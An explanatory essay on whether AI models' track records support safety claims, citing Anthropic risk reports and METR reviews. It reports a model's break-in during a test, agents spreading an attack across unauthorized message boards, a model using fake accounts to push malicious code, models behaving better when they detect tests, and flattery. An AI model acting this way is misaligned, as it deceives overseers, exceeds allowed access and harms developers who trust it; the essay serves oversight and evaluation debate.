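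Anthropic's August risk report concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend. In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough. They put less weight on its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

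If a model has been harmless mainly because it couldn't do much damage, its clean record is poor evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. A car's software can improve without increasing the worst harm the car can cause, but each new AI model may be able to cause harms that the last one could not.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

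Anthropic has since given METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or has commercial value. Those are real reasons, but withholding the information leaves the public dependent on the evaluator's word. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

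A defensible public statement can still omit useful information about uncertainty. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's August report also disclosed alarming things the company could have kept quiet. One was that contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months while the bioweapon filters were off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

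An honest developer can still miss incidents. Anthropic's first search overlooked a break-in in January 2026 by an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose weeks of trouble-free public use had reassured METR in March. The break-in happened during a test, so METR's statement about public use was still accurate, but Anthropic's list of known incidents was incomplete for seven months. The company found the break-in in August, when the prospect of an outside review led it to gather transcripts for METR.

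Interpreting incidents is a separate problem. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic who says Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfigured test, not misaligned goals, best explained its incidents, then walked the letter back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better.

### One flaw copied to every user

Everyone who uses a given model uses the same software, so one flaw can affect them all at once. The July attack suggests that agents can also spread bad behavior among themselves. Of the 533 agents active on their message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in. The failure-free formula applies only when failures are independent, so it would badly understate the risk from agents like these.

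This is partly a difference of degree, since Waymo's cars share software too. The best reply is that a developer can correct every copy just as quickly, while a carmaker would need months to replace a faulty part. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, days after releasing it.

However, a developer can only correct problems it has noticed. Anthropic's contractors worked without the bioweapon filters for eleven months, and OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. A developer also can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

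### Harms that cannot be undone

Withdrawing a model cannot undo some harms, such as data theft or someone learning how to build a weapon. Anthropic assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones in its risk report, because a company that detects a reversible problem may still have time to fix it.

Governments allow driving even though road deaths are irreversible, and most AI mistakes are much easier to put right than a crash. A wrong refund or a faulty piece of code usually wastes time and money. Where each mistake harms one person, a regulator can allow the product, count early mistakes and stop it before there are many more. This approach works poorly for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, since the first failure might be the catastrophe. Nuclear power is a closer comparison for that risk than cars or drones.

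### Models that behave differently when tested

A model may recognize a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. In its March review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about this issue, because test awareness could make good results less reassuring.

Evidence on whether AI has an operating record is hard to interpret. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models had detected the test.

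Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers helped expose this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model can also learn to recognize tests, and unlike Volkswagen's software, it can do so without anyone intending it, but measuring real use is still the best remedy.

If test results are less trustworthy for AI than for cars, a regulator has more reason to want an operating record instead of a laboratory result. The record would have to include a sample of ordinary use that outsiders had checked. For agents that can run commands, the developer would also have to store the logs where the agents could not alter them.
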